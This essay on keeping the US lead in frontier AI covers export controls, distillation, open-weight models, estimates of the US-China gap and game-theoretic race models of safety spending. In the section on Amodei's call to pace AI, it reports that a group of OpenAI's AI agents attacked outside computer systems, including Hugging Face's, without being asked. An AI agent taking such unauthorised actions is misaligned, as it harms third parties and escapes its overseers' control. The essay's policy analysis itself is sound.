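# Keeping the United States' lead in frontier AI without pushing Chinese developers to cut safety work

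## The dilemma and its terms

Since 2022 the United States has treated its lead over China in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, as a matter of national security. Analysts usually measure the lead by how many months the best Chinese models trail the best American ones. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), testimony to a US House committee, put the gap at several months or more. Washington defends its lead mainly through export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips, chipmaking tools and sometimes AI models to China.

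Many people who fear the dangers of AI support these controls because a developer with no rival close behind can stop to test a model, or delay it, without losing much. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, asked for slower AI development and, in the same essay, for democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", NDTV reported. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had used the same phrase in September 2022, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*.

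Measures that lengthen the United States' lead in frontier AI also affect Chinese companies, which build powerful AI themselves and decide how carefully to do it. If those companies are short of chips, behind their rivals and suspicious of American motives, they may do less to make their models safe. The United States would then have more room to be cautious while China became less so, and a policy that serves one of these aims may harm the other.

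### The Chinese developers and their chips

Seven companies come up repeatedly in this debate. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are large internet groups that can fund AI from their other businesses. Alibaba makes the Qwen models, ByteDance owns TikTok and Tencent runs the messaging app WeChat. DeepSeek, Moonshot (maker of the Kimi models), Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and MiniMax are younger and smaller. In Chan's account, these start-ups are under the most pressure because they lack capital as well as chips. Even the large groups spend far less than their American counterparts. Alibaba planned to put about $53 billion into AI over three years, while Microsoft spent roughly $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone.

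Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models. Larger training runs have been observed to yield more capable models, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Running a trained model also takes chip time for every answer. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) reports that DeepSeek had to restrict access to its R1 model after releasing it in early 2025, presumably because it lacked the chips to serve its users. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. Chinese substitutes are weaker. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank that favours US export controls, rates Nvidia's leading chips at five to eight times the power of the best from Huawei, China's main chip designer.

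Safety work uses the same pool of chips as developing the next model, so chip time used for safety experiments is not available for that model. To test a model for dangerous abilities, a team must run it thousands of times. Alignment research, the attempt to make models reliably do what people intend, often requires training many variants of a model.

### Export controls from 2018 to December 2026

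The present phase began in 2018, when American officials started pressing the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, extreme ultraviolet lithography tools, which print the finest circuits on silicon. No other company makes these tools, and China has never received one. The first Trump administration also put Huawei and other Chinese firms on the Entity List, a register of companies to which exporters may not ship certain goods without a licence. In 2020 it extended the restrictions to manufacturers anywhere that used American technology to make chips for Huawei.

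In October 2022 the Biden administration went from restricting sales to single companies to restricting sales to all of China of the most advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and the tools for making them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces the controls, justified them on the grounds that advanced chips confer a military advantage. China accused the United States of trying to "maliciously block and suppress Chinese businesses", according to a chronology in Solar Daily.

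To stay within the limits, Nvidia cut the speed at which its chips exchange data from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold them in China as the A800 and H800, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). DeepSeek trained its best-known models on H800s. In October 2023 BIS rewrote the limits to count a chip's total processing performance and its performance relative to its size, which caught both products. Nvidia then introduced a weaker chip, the H20. In December 2024 BIS added controls on the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips depend on. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration announced a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, which would also have covered the trained parameters of the most advanced closed American models. The second Trump administration declined to enforce the rule in May 2025 but did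 not formally withdraw it until November 2026.

The H20 was the first chip that Washington banned and then released. Becher's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* dates the ban to April 2025 and the reversal to July. In August the administration approved sales on condition that the US government receive 15% of the proceeds. Chinese regulators, however, raised security concerns about the H20, and in September they effectively blacklisted another chip that Nvidia had designed for China.

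Much the same thing happened on a larger scale with the H200, a much stronger chip one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell line. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers. Under a January 2026 rule, BIS reviews licence applications case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions, including independent testing in the United States and a cap on shipments to China at half the quantity sold to American customers. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the administration approved shipping nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, according to licensing data cited in Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*.

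Few of those chips arrived. In July 2026 the official in charge of the controls told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent take their first deliveries in August but required them to keep most of their American-licensed allowance outside the mainland. By early November about 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese permission to cross the border. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* attributes this to Beijing's reluctance to rely more on American technology, even as Chinese companies were paying about three times the previous year's price for H200 servers on the unofficial market. Nvidia then stopped shipping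 licensed chips of this generation to China, without saying why. The shortage in late 2026 is therefore partly the result of Beijing's decisions, which makes it hard to blame entirely on Washington.

American policy has tightened again. Since 19 November, a new rule has limited the supply of chips to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach three more measures to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, the Match Act would restrict more chipmaking tools, and the Chip Security Act would require exported chips to be trackable. Congress has not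 yet passed the bill.

### Distillation and open weights

Chips are only one way to the frontier. Another is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is over distillation without the owner's consent. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all described such campaigns, hidden behind networks of accounts, and Anthropic has named DeepSeek among the Chinese companies responsible. In September 2026 Anthropic made a different accusation against Moonshot, that it had passed nearly 300,000 requests from Moonshot users to Anthropic's Claude and presented the replies as its own. China called the recent American accusations groundless.

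Distillation is one form of fast following, in which a developer advances cheaply by learning from a leader through the leader's outputs, published methods, cheaper data or theft. Chan doubts that distillation explains most of China's progress, because it can improve a model only so far and American researchers recognise original work in the Chinese companies' papers. Distillation still matters for safety, because a company that copies a model's abilities does not need to repeat the tests that the original developer ran on them.

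Most leading Chinese developers also release open-weight models. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run and alter the model on their own machines. The best American models are mostly closed, so users can reach them only through the company's own service. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) show in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that Alibaba released more than 100 open-weight models from a single Qwen generation in 2024, and that Zhipu and Moonshot have both moved towards openness. They argue that American restrictions helped to push China this way. Around major American policy events, weekly copies of language-model code repositories rose by 0.143 per repository for those linked to China and by 0.012 for American ones. The timing fits their argument but doesn't prove it, and Chinese policy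 had favoured open source well before the chip controls.

Releasing a model's weights matters for safety because it is permanent. The developer of a closed model can watch for suspicious use, block an account or withdraw the model, but it loses these options once the weights are public. A user with modest skill can then retrain the model to remove its refusals. The developer therefore has to do any testing it plans before release.

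### Safety work and political content control

In this report, safety work covers testing for dangerous capabilities (such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon), alignment research, safeguards against misuse, and the protection of model weights from theft. One example is making models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it would normally refuse, such as instructions for a cyberattack. Chan notes that CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has found Chinese models less resistant to jailbreaks than American ones.

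Political content control is different from safety work. Chinese law requires public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and a Chinese model will typically decline to discuss the army's killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and the two kinds of work can share staff and techniques, since a filter that catches one forbidden subject can catch another. But a company could employ hundreds of people on political filtering and never check whether its model can help with a biological weapon. Counting the two together would make Chinese safety work look larger than it is, and could hide a decline in the work that matters to people outside China.

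### The pressure argument

With these terms in place, the case against pressing Chinese developers too hard comes down to five premises:

1. American policy makes Chinese developers poorer in compute, keeps them behind, or makes them distrustful.
2. Each of these conditions reduces the safety work they do.
3. Without the pressure, they would do more of it.
4. The loss matters to the world.
5. The United States can keep its lead in ways that press less.

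The conclusion is that the United States should choose ways of keeping its lead that don't push Chinese developers to cut safety work. The first four premises, if true, establish that the lead has a hidden downside, but only the fifth makes that downside a reason to change policy. Someone who rejects the fifth has to weigh the time gained against the caution lost, and may still prefer the time.

The third premise makes a separate claim from the second. Suppose that a start-up short of chips runs no safety experiments. The shortage may have stopped it, or nobody at the company may have wanted the experiments, in which case extra chips would go into a bigger model. The fourth premise rests on the fact that models cross borders. Chan warns that an attacker could divide a task between American and Chinese models so that no single company sees the whole, and open-weight models are available to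 attackers everywhere.

The first two premises involve three mechanisms: shortage, catch-up pressure and distrust. In a shortage, developers have too little compute, money or staff, and safety work loses out to training and paying customers. Under catch-up pressure, a developer with enough chips but an inferior model skips a month of testing because the delay would lose it users, investors or standing. Distrust leads Chinese companies and officials to see AI safety as an American tool for holding China back, so they discount warnings or refuse to talk. Jiang Tianjiao, who studies AI governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, told reporters before the September 2026 summit between Trump and Xi Jinping that dialogue on sensitive technical questions first needs "mutual political trust", and that China would like the export controls and blacklistings removed.

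The first two premises need only one of the three routes to hold all the way from American policy to less safety work. But the routes respond to different policies. Selling more chips would ease a shortage, provided that Beijing let them in. Taking a company off a blacklist might reduce distrust without adding any compute. Catch-up pressure is harder to relieve because it comes from the gap itself. Even if the United States won its lead entirely by outspending China, with no export controls, Chinese developers would still be behind and in a hurry.

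## How long the American lead is and what it is meant to buy

The pressure argument and the case for a long lead both depend on the size of the American lead. Most estimates made in 2026 put it between three and nine months, although on one popular index it briefly shrank to about six weeks. Much of the disagreement comes from how and when analysts measure it.

### Measuring a lead in months

Analysts can measure the American lead backward, as how long ago the best American model was as good as the best Chinese model is today, or forward, as how long China will need to match today's best American model. The blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) explains that people usually mean the backward gap, because the forward gap is a forecast that depends on guesses about compute, talent and the rate of progress. The forward gap matters more for safety,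 because a company considering holding a model back for three months needs to know when a rival will have something as good.

Measuring the lead requires a common scale for models that took different tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, builds one from the results of many benchmarks, which are standard tests of skills such as coding, mathematics and reasoning. Its Epoch Capabilities Index uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. The method estimates each benchmark's difficulty, which is the ability a model needs to score 50%, and its slope, which is how sharply scores rise with ability. It also gives each model the single ability score that best fits its results, so a model can miss some tests and still get a score.

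Epoch AI measures the gap on a given day by finding the last date on which the best American model scored no higher than the best Chinese model has so far, treating scores within one point as equal. The widest gap was 14 months, from the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 to May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed it. Between 2023 and the end of 2025 the gap averaged seven months and never fell below four.

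Measured this way, the gap shrinks suddenly when a strong Chinese model appears, then grows by a day every day until the next one. Anyone who writes about the race in the week of a Chinese release therefore sees the gap at its smallest.

Public release dates probably make the American lead look shorter than it is. Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, from 24 February 2026, but the company didn't announce it until 7 April, and then only for selected partners. An analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, argues that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. The author therefore adds two months to the measured lead, which is a personal estimate and not a calculation. According to scaling01, American companies' more thorough safety testing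 could by itself hide about a month. If that is right, American companies already use part of their lead for safety work, and measuring the lead by release dates leaves that part out.

### The gap in 2026

Moonshot announced its open-weight model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) the next day. Estimates of how far the model trails the American frontier depend heavily on the index used. On the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, Kimi K3 ranked third in the world, and scaling01 put it about a month and a half behind. Preliminary results on Epoch AI's index put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind.

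The two indexes give weight to different abilities. Agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. According to ChinaTalk's analysis, Chinese developers are closest to American ones in agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software by itself. Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks included no tests of hacking, biology, chemistry or safety.

The forward gap was longer than either figure. By extending the trend lines, scaling01 projected that a Chinese model would reach Mythos Preview's estimated score in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced the model, with a range of about nine to 14 months. Mythos Preview did not affect the backward measure, because Kimi K3 scored far below it.

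Most other estimates from 2026 are close to Epoch AI's average. After Kimi K3's release, the Council on Foreign Relations put China six to eight months behind. According to NDTV, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models matched closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months between open-weight and closed models since January 2026. These last two figures compare open models with closed ones, so they approximate the US lead over China only as long as the best Chinese models stay open.

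By late November the gap seemed to be widening again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 points on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47. Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the preceding weeks, adding tests on which Chinese models do worse, so these scores aren't directly comparable with July's. Epoch AI put Zhipu's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, which is not Anthropic's strongest model. The nine-month figure in Tom's Hardware is a plausible projection of how large the gap could become if tighter rules on renting chips and new defences against distillation slow Chinese developers further.

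### From compute to months

Chips explain much of the gap, and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that favours tighter export controls, has tried to work out how much. ChinaTalk's analysis sets out the calculation:

1. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad.
2. Going by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months.
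3. Published experiments, including DeepSeek's work on distilling its R1 model, give a rough idea of how much a weaker model gains from a stronger one's outputs. From these IFP estimates that distillation wins back about 6.5 months for China.
4. This leaves a lead of about 6.5 months, close to the seven that Epoch AI measures.

Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the previous compute, so it makes sense to count compute in doublings. A sixteenfold difference is four doublings, and 13 months divided by four is 3.25 months per doubling. The 6.5 months that distillation recovers are therefore worth two doublings, or four times the chips. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, also says distillation is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

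The answer depends heavily on the ratio of 16. A Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025, which Just Security cites, gave the United States 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%, a ratio of only about five. In its own report of August 2026, IFP used a ratio of about ten. At 3.25 months per doubling, the three ratios give quite different results:

| American advantage in compute | Lead from compute alone | Months left for distillation and other catching up, if the true lead is seven |
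|---|---|---|
| 5.3 times (Federal Reserve, in Just Security) | 7.8 months | 0.8 |
| 10 times (IFP, August 2026) | 10.8 months | 3.8 |
| 16 times (IFP's calculation, in ChinaTalk) | 13 months | 6 |

Using the Federal Reserve's shares would leave almost nothing for distillation to explain, but that test is too harsh because the shares cover everything in each country, while the ratio of 16 compares the companies that build frontier models. The disparity is certainly large for the start-ups. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu together. Still, using IFP's own later ratio reduces the time that distillation and other catching up have to explain from 6 months to 3.8.

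IFP's August figures also don't fit the same relationship between compute and lead. IFP attributes an eight-month lead to a tenfold compute advantage. It adds that stopping distillation could lengthen the lead by about another seven months, citing an estimate from the American industry, which wants distillation stopped. The total would be 15 months, more than the 13 months expected from a larger compute advantage.

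The calculation also assumes that Chinese developers get no more out of each chip than American ones do. But AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* credits Chinese companies with leading the world in research on efficient models, such as DeepSeek's Multi-head Latent Attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs. ChinaTalk counters that companies with more compute can run more experiments and so should find more of these techniques, and that American developers can read the Chinese papers too. This argument is convincing about the long run but less so about any particular half-year, when one good idea from DeepSeek may gain Chinese developers a month or two.

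The evidence on how much distillation helps is thin. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a DeepSeek experiment in which a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. But a small model learning from a much stronger one in the same company is a very different case from a large model closing the last few months to the frontier. Anthropic counted more than 180 million messages that five Chinese companies collected from its models in five months, which shows the scale of the copying but not what the companies gained from it. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* judges the effect of the campaigns that Anthropic described earlier to be very mixed, and notes that most distillation is routine cleaning and refining of data.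 Chan also doubts that copying explains most of China's progress. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft is closer to IFP's view, and estimates that the gap could almost double without copying.

Perhaps the most telling evidence comes from ByteDance. In July 2026 its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff they could no longer distill other companies' models, and acknowledged that the decision was causing the company to fall behind. He thought distillation could keep a company close to the frontier but would not take it past the leader.

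Distillation is only one kind of fast following. American companies buy practice tasks and specialist datasets for training when they are new and expensive, and a Chinese company can often buy the same material months later for much less. ChinaTalk's analysis estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without fast following of any kind.

If Chinese developers close anything like half of the potential lead by copying, the length of the lead depends partly on how fast American developers move. Hindustan Times compares Chinese developers to a water-skier, who can briefly move faster than the boat but can't keep going without it. When American developers slow down, Chinese ones have less to copy and may slow down too, so the United States could delay for longer than the measured lead suggests. How much longer depends on how much of the lead is lost to copying, which could be anywhere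 from about one month to seven on the available evidence.

### The case that a lead makes AI safer

Dario Amodei gave an early version of the argument in an interview with ChinaTalk in 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1. If the United States and China are level at every stage, he said, both have strong economic and military reasons to keep going whatever the danger. Opponents of American safety legislation would then be right that slowing down lets China jump ahead. But if American companies were two years ahead, they might spend six months making their models safe and still lead.

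Amodei thought the United States could stay ahead of China by speeding up its own work or by slowing China's. He preferred export controls, which widen the gap without rushing American developers, because speeding up leaves less time for care. He also distinguished foreign rivals from domestic ones, because Congress can bind every American developer with one law, but there is no authority over both the United States and China. He acknowledged that the plan might be futile.

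By May 2026 Anthropic was aiming for an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Its policy paper *2028* (2026) calls for tighter chip controls and action against distillation to secure that lead. Anthropic warns that in a neck-and-neck race, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments might avoid regulating for fear of falling behind. This is close to what the pressure argument calls catch-up pressure, but Anthropic draws the opposite conclusion, that the gap should grow. Its warning covers companies that are level or nearly level, and doesn't settle how a Chinese developer would behave with a rival two years ahead, which theorists of technology races have tried to model. Anthropic also expects safety talks with China to go best when the United States has a large advantage, but gives little evidence for this.

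Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and asked American companies to slow down as well. He calls this pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and because a group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked outside computer systems without being asked to, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time, unlike today's, were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

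A lead can also give other people time to prepare. Before releasing a comparable model to the public, Anthropic let selected organisations use Mythos Preview to find weaknesses in their own software. With the model's help, the Firefox browser's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 takes to be a smaller relative with more safety training. No Chinese developer had a comparable model during those weeks, so defenders could repair software before attackers had the same tool. In August, IFP expected Chinese organisations to have a model as capable as Mythos Preview by the end of 2026 and urged the government to use the remaining four months to strengthen cyber defences. This is the clearest recent case of an American company using its lead for safety, and the nine weeks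 were well within the average lead of seven months.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends. It competes with DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, and measures that limit their chips or stop them copying Claude would help it win customers. In the 2025 interview, Amodei described DeepSeek as a new competitor. This interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's own defences against distillation may cost it 5% to 7% of its revenue. But its estimates of what Chinese developers gain from distillation deserve the same caution as any company's claims about its rivals.

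### How much lead would be enough

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could comfortably slow down. None had a clear answer, though several had told Qian that stricter export controls would make it easier to pace AI development. Qian concludes that the working answer is "the larger, the better", which means the United States may never consider its lead large enough to slow down.

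According to Qian, policymakers don't judge China by benchmarks alone. They also worry about its engineers, electricity and data, though Qian argues that none of these would decide a race at the frontier. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but most of it goes to industry, and more power does not make up for missing chips. Of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. If fear of China is based on advantages like these, a longer lead on benchmarks will not remove it, and policymakers can keep using "get ahead first" as a reason not to regulate.

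In 2025 Amodei imagined using six months of a 24-month lead, or a quarter of it. A quarter of a seven-month lead is less than two months, and a quarter of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for is three to six months. The essay of September 2026 calls for an extra year or two for alignment research and says that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead, so a seven-month lead is far too short. Either the lead has to grow a good deal, or China has to slow down as well, through an agreement or because it has less to copy. Amodei's plan includes coordination with China as its third step, but he expects some steps to be much harder than others.

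The same lead can also be an argument for speed. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours. Amodei sees a gap of that size as a margin to protect and then use, while Sacks saw it as a reason not to lose any time. Benchmarks can't settle this disagreement because it is about how to use the lead. Sacks's policy was also inconsistent, because he pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad, which would have shortened the lead.

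Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what the United States is supposed to lead in. One country could have the best model on benchmarks while the other has more AI in its factories or better cyber defences, and a lead matters for security only if it changes what one side can do to the other. He also warns that, faced with an overwhelming American lead, China might think it was running out of time to act. He cites an FP Analytics report that raised the possibility that Beijing would act against Taiwan, or disrupt American AI development, before the advantage became permanent. This can't be tested in advance, but it weakens the idea that each extra month of lead makes the world safer, because the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants are more likely to provoke such a reaction than the present lead of seven months.

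### Rivalry among American companies

A lead over China gives American companies time to be careful, but it doesn't oblige them to be. IFP hopes that a secure lead would let them move compute from automating AI research to alignment, security and ordinary commercial products. A company could instead use the time to build the next model sooner, particularly if it expects an American rival to do so.

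American companies are much closer to one another than to their Chinese competitors. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol a month later. On scaling01's trend lines for the Artificial Analysis index, the two companies follow almost the same path. Chip controls against China do not change this. If OpenAI fears losing customers to Anthropic next month, it has a reason to shorten its safety tests even if the best Chinese model is two years behind.

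Amodei accepts that commercial rivalry can start a race to the bottom, so his plan begins with outside evaluators working inside each company. Anthropic has promised to accept them whatever other companies do. The plan then adds common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries. He concedes that some coordination between competitors is legally difficult and would need the government's help. The 2025 argument for export controls also relied on the government, since it assumed that American companies could be careful together because one law could bind them all.

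## What models of competition predict about safety spending

Anthropic's warning is about companies that are nearly level, while the pressure argument is about a developer that is well behind. Economists and AI researchers have analysed both cases with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what a rival chooses. They usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own. Three models that are closely relevant to the United States and China predict different effects of a longer lead on the side that is behind, mostly because they differ in a few assumptions.

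### When both sides know the lead

The oldest model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team that leads by 0.2 in capability can choose a safety level of just under 0.2 and still beat a rival that takes no precautions.

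A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, no matter which team causes the disaster. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity, which measures how much it dreads the rival winning. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams are racing and each knows the other's capability. The leader's safety follows in four steps:

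1. The runner-up can win only by taking fewer precautions than the leader. It draws level when its safety equals the leader's safety minus the lead, and going slightly lower puts it in front.
2. If it overtakes in this way, its expected payoff is its own chance of success, which is almost exactly the leader's safety minus the lead.
3. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is the leader's safety multiplied by 1 minus enmity.
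4. Overtaking therefore pays only if the leader's safety multiplied by enmity is greater than the lead.

The leader chooses the highest level of safety that doesn't tempt the runner-up to overtake. That level is the lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) repeats it with the payoffs written out.

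The original paper doesn't specify the runner-up's safety level, because only the winner's safety affects anyone in the model. But the equilibrium implies one. If the runner-up took more precautions than it needed to match the leader's score, the leader could add precautions and still win, which would again give the runner-up a reason to overtake. The choices are stable only when the scores are equal, so the runner-up's safety is the leader's safety minus the lead. When the lead is greater than enmity, however, the leader is completely safe, and the runner-up can choose any level from 1 minus the lead upwards.

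Some invented numbers show how the lead and enmity work against each other:

| Case | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Runner-up's safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Longer lead, same enmity | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Longer lead, a little more enmity | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Longer lead, much more enmity | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Same lead, much more enmity | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.07 |

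If export controls lengthen the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and enmity stays at 0.5, both sides become safer. A runner-up that is further behind has to give up more safety to win, so it is less tempted to try. The leader can then increase its safety by more than the lead grew, and the runner-up can add some too. This contradicts the simplest version of catch-up pressure, in which a longer lead alone makes the runner-up careless.

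The result changes if the controls also make China fear an American victory more. At an enmity of 0.75, the leader is exactly as safe as it was at the start, despite its longer lead, and the runner-up is half as safe. At an enmity of 0.6, the leader is safer and the runner-up is as safe as it was at the start. Between these two values, the American side becomes safer and the Chinese side less safe, which is the trade-off that the pressure argument describes. In the last row, the policy antagonises China without lengthening the lead, and both sides become less safe.

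Enmity also has a large effect on the average danger. When two teams have full information and the largest possible gap in capability equals the capability a team gives up for complete safety, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a 67% chance of disaster at an enmity of 1 and a 42% chance at an enmity of 0.5.

Bova and colleagues suggest lowering enmity with a clause that commits the winner to giving away part of its profits. Enmity here is how much each side dreads the other's victory relative to a disaster. If each side promises half of the prize to causes whose success it dreads only 40% as much as a disaster, an enmity of 0.75 falls to an effective 0.47. With a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety then rises from 0.40 to 0.64 and the runner-up's from 0.10 to 0.34. Such a promise is hard to imagine between Washington and Beijing, where the prize includes military power, but the example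 shows how much safety could rise if each side feared defeat less.

### How well the lead-and-enmity model fits

A lead in months can be roughly converted to the model's scale by dividing it by the time complete safety would take. Amodei wants an extra year or two for alignment research. If complete safety takes one year, a seven-month lead is about 0.58, and with an enmity of 0.75 the American side would choose a safety level of 0.78. If it takes two years, the lead is about 0.29 and the safety level is 0.39. A lead as long as the time needed for complete safety would let the leader be completely safe at any level of enmity up to 1. This supports Anthropic's aim of a 12 to 24 month lead, provided that the leader uses the whole lead for safety work.

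The model's teams correspond less well to the United States and China. The leader's safety depends on its gap over the second-best team, and in late 2026 the top two are probably both American. If each company is a team, Anthropic's safety depends on how close OpenAI is, and holding back DeepSeek doesn't affect it. The model describes the United States and China only if each country acts as one team, which would require American companies to coordinate as Amodei proposes.

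Armstrong and colleagues also fix enmity in advance and make it the same between every pair of teams. The case against export controls rests largely on their effect on enmity, which the model does not estimate. China's enmity could also differ from America's. The runner-up's enmity determines whether it is tempted to overtake, so China's fear of an American victory would affect the leader's safety more than American fear of a Chinese one.

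Finally, Armstrong and colleagues find, to their own surprise, that the race is more dangerous when both sides know who is ahead and by how much. In the example with two teams and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 50% when nobody knows anyone's capability and 67% when everybody knows everyone's. Real developers are somewhere in between. They can read each other's benchmark scores, but Chinese companies could not see Claude Mythos Preview during the six weeks when only Anthropic's staff were using it.

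### What dearer compute does to safety

Besides affecting enmity, export controls make compute scarcer and more expensive for one side. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of all developers' combined performance. If a disaster happens, nobody gets the prize and every developer also suffers a loss. The model measures safety as the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster, so a value of 3 means three-to-one odds in favour of avoiding one.

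Three numbers describe the technology. Alpha measures how strongly safety responds to the compute spent on it, and beta does the same for performance. Theta measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If alpha is 0.5, quadrupling safety compute doubles the odds of avoiding disaster, provided performance stays the same. If theta is 1, doubling performance halves those odds.

If every developer's compute grows by the same factor and each keeps the same split between safety and performance, the extra safety compute multiplies the odds of avoiding disaster by that factor raised to the power alpha. The extra performance divides those odds by the factor raised to the power theta times beta. More compute therefore makes a disaster less likely if alpha is greater than theta times beta, and more likely if alpha is smaller. More expensive compute has the opposite effect, so it improves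 safety only if theta is greater than alpha divided by beta. Roughly, this is when the added risk from performance would outweigh the benefit of the safety work done with the same compute. Jensen and colleagues then let developers change their split and solved the model numerically. They found the same threshold for identical developers.

When alpha and beta are both 0.5, the threshold for theta is 1. Cutting everyone's compute by three-quarters then lowers the odds of a safe outcome by 29% if theta is 0.5, but doubles them if theta is 2. The shortage route in the pressure argument depends on something like the first case, while many supporters of chip controls implicitly assume the second.

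Jensen and colleagues do not estimate theta. They cite 2022 research in which language models became more helpful and less harmful at similar rates as they grew, which suggests that cheaper compute could sometimes help. But those models mainly answered questions, while models in 2026 can break into computer systems, and each improvement in such skills may require more testing and stronger safeguards than the last. If so, theta is higher now, which strengthens the case for restricting compute.

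### A price rise for one side only

An export control raises the price of chips for China alone. A limit on quantity has much the same effect as a higher price, because a company that can get only so many chips divides them among its uses as it would if the price had led it to buy that number. Chinese companies also pay more money for chips when they buy them on the unofficial market.

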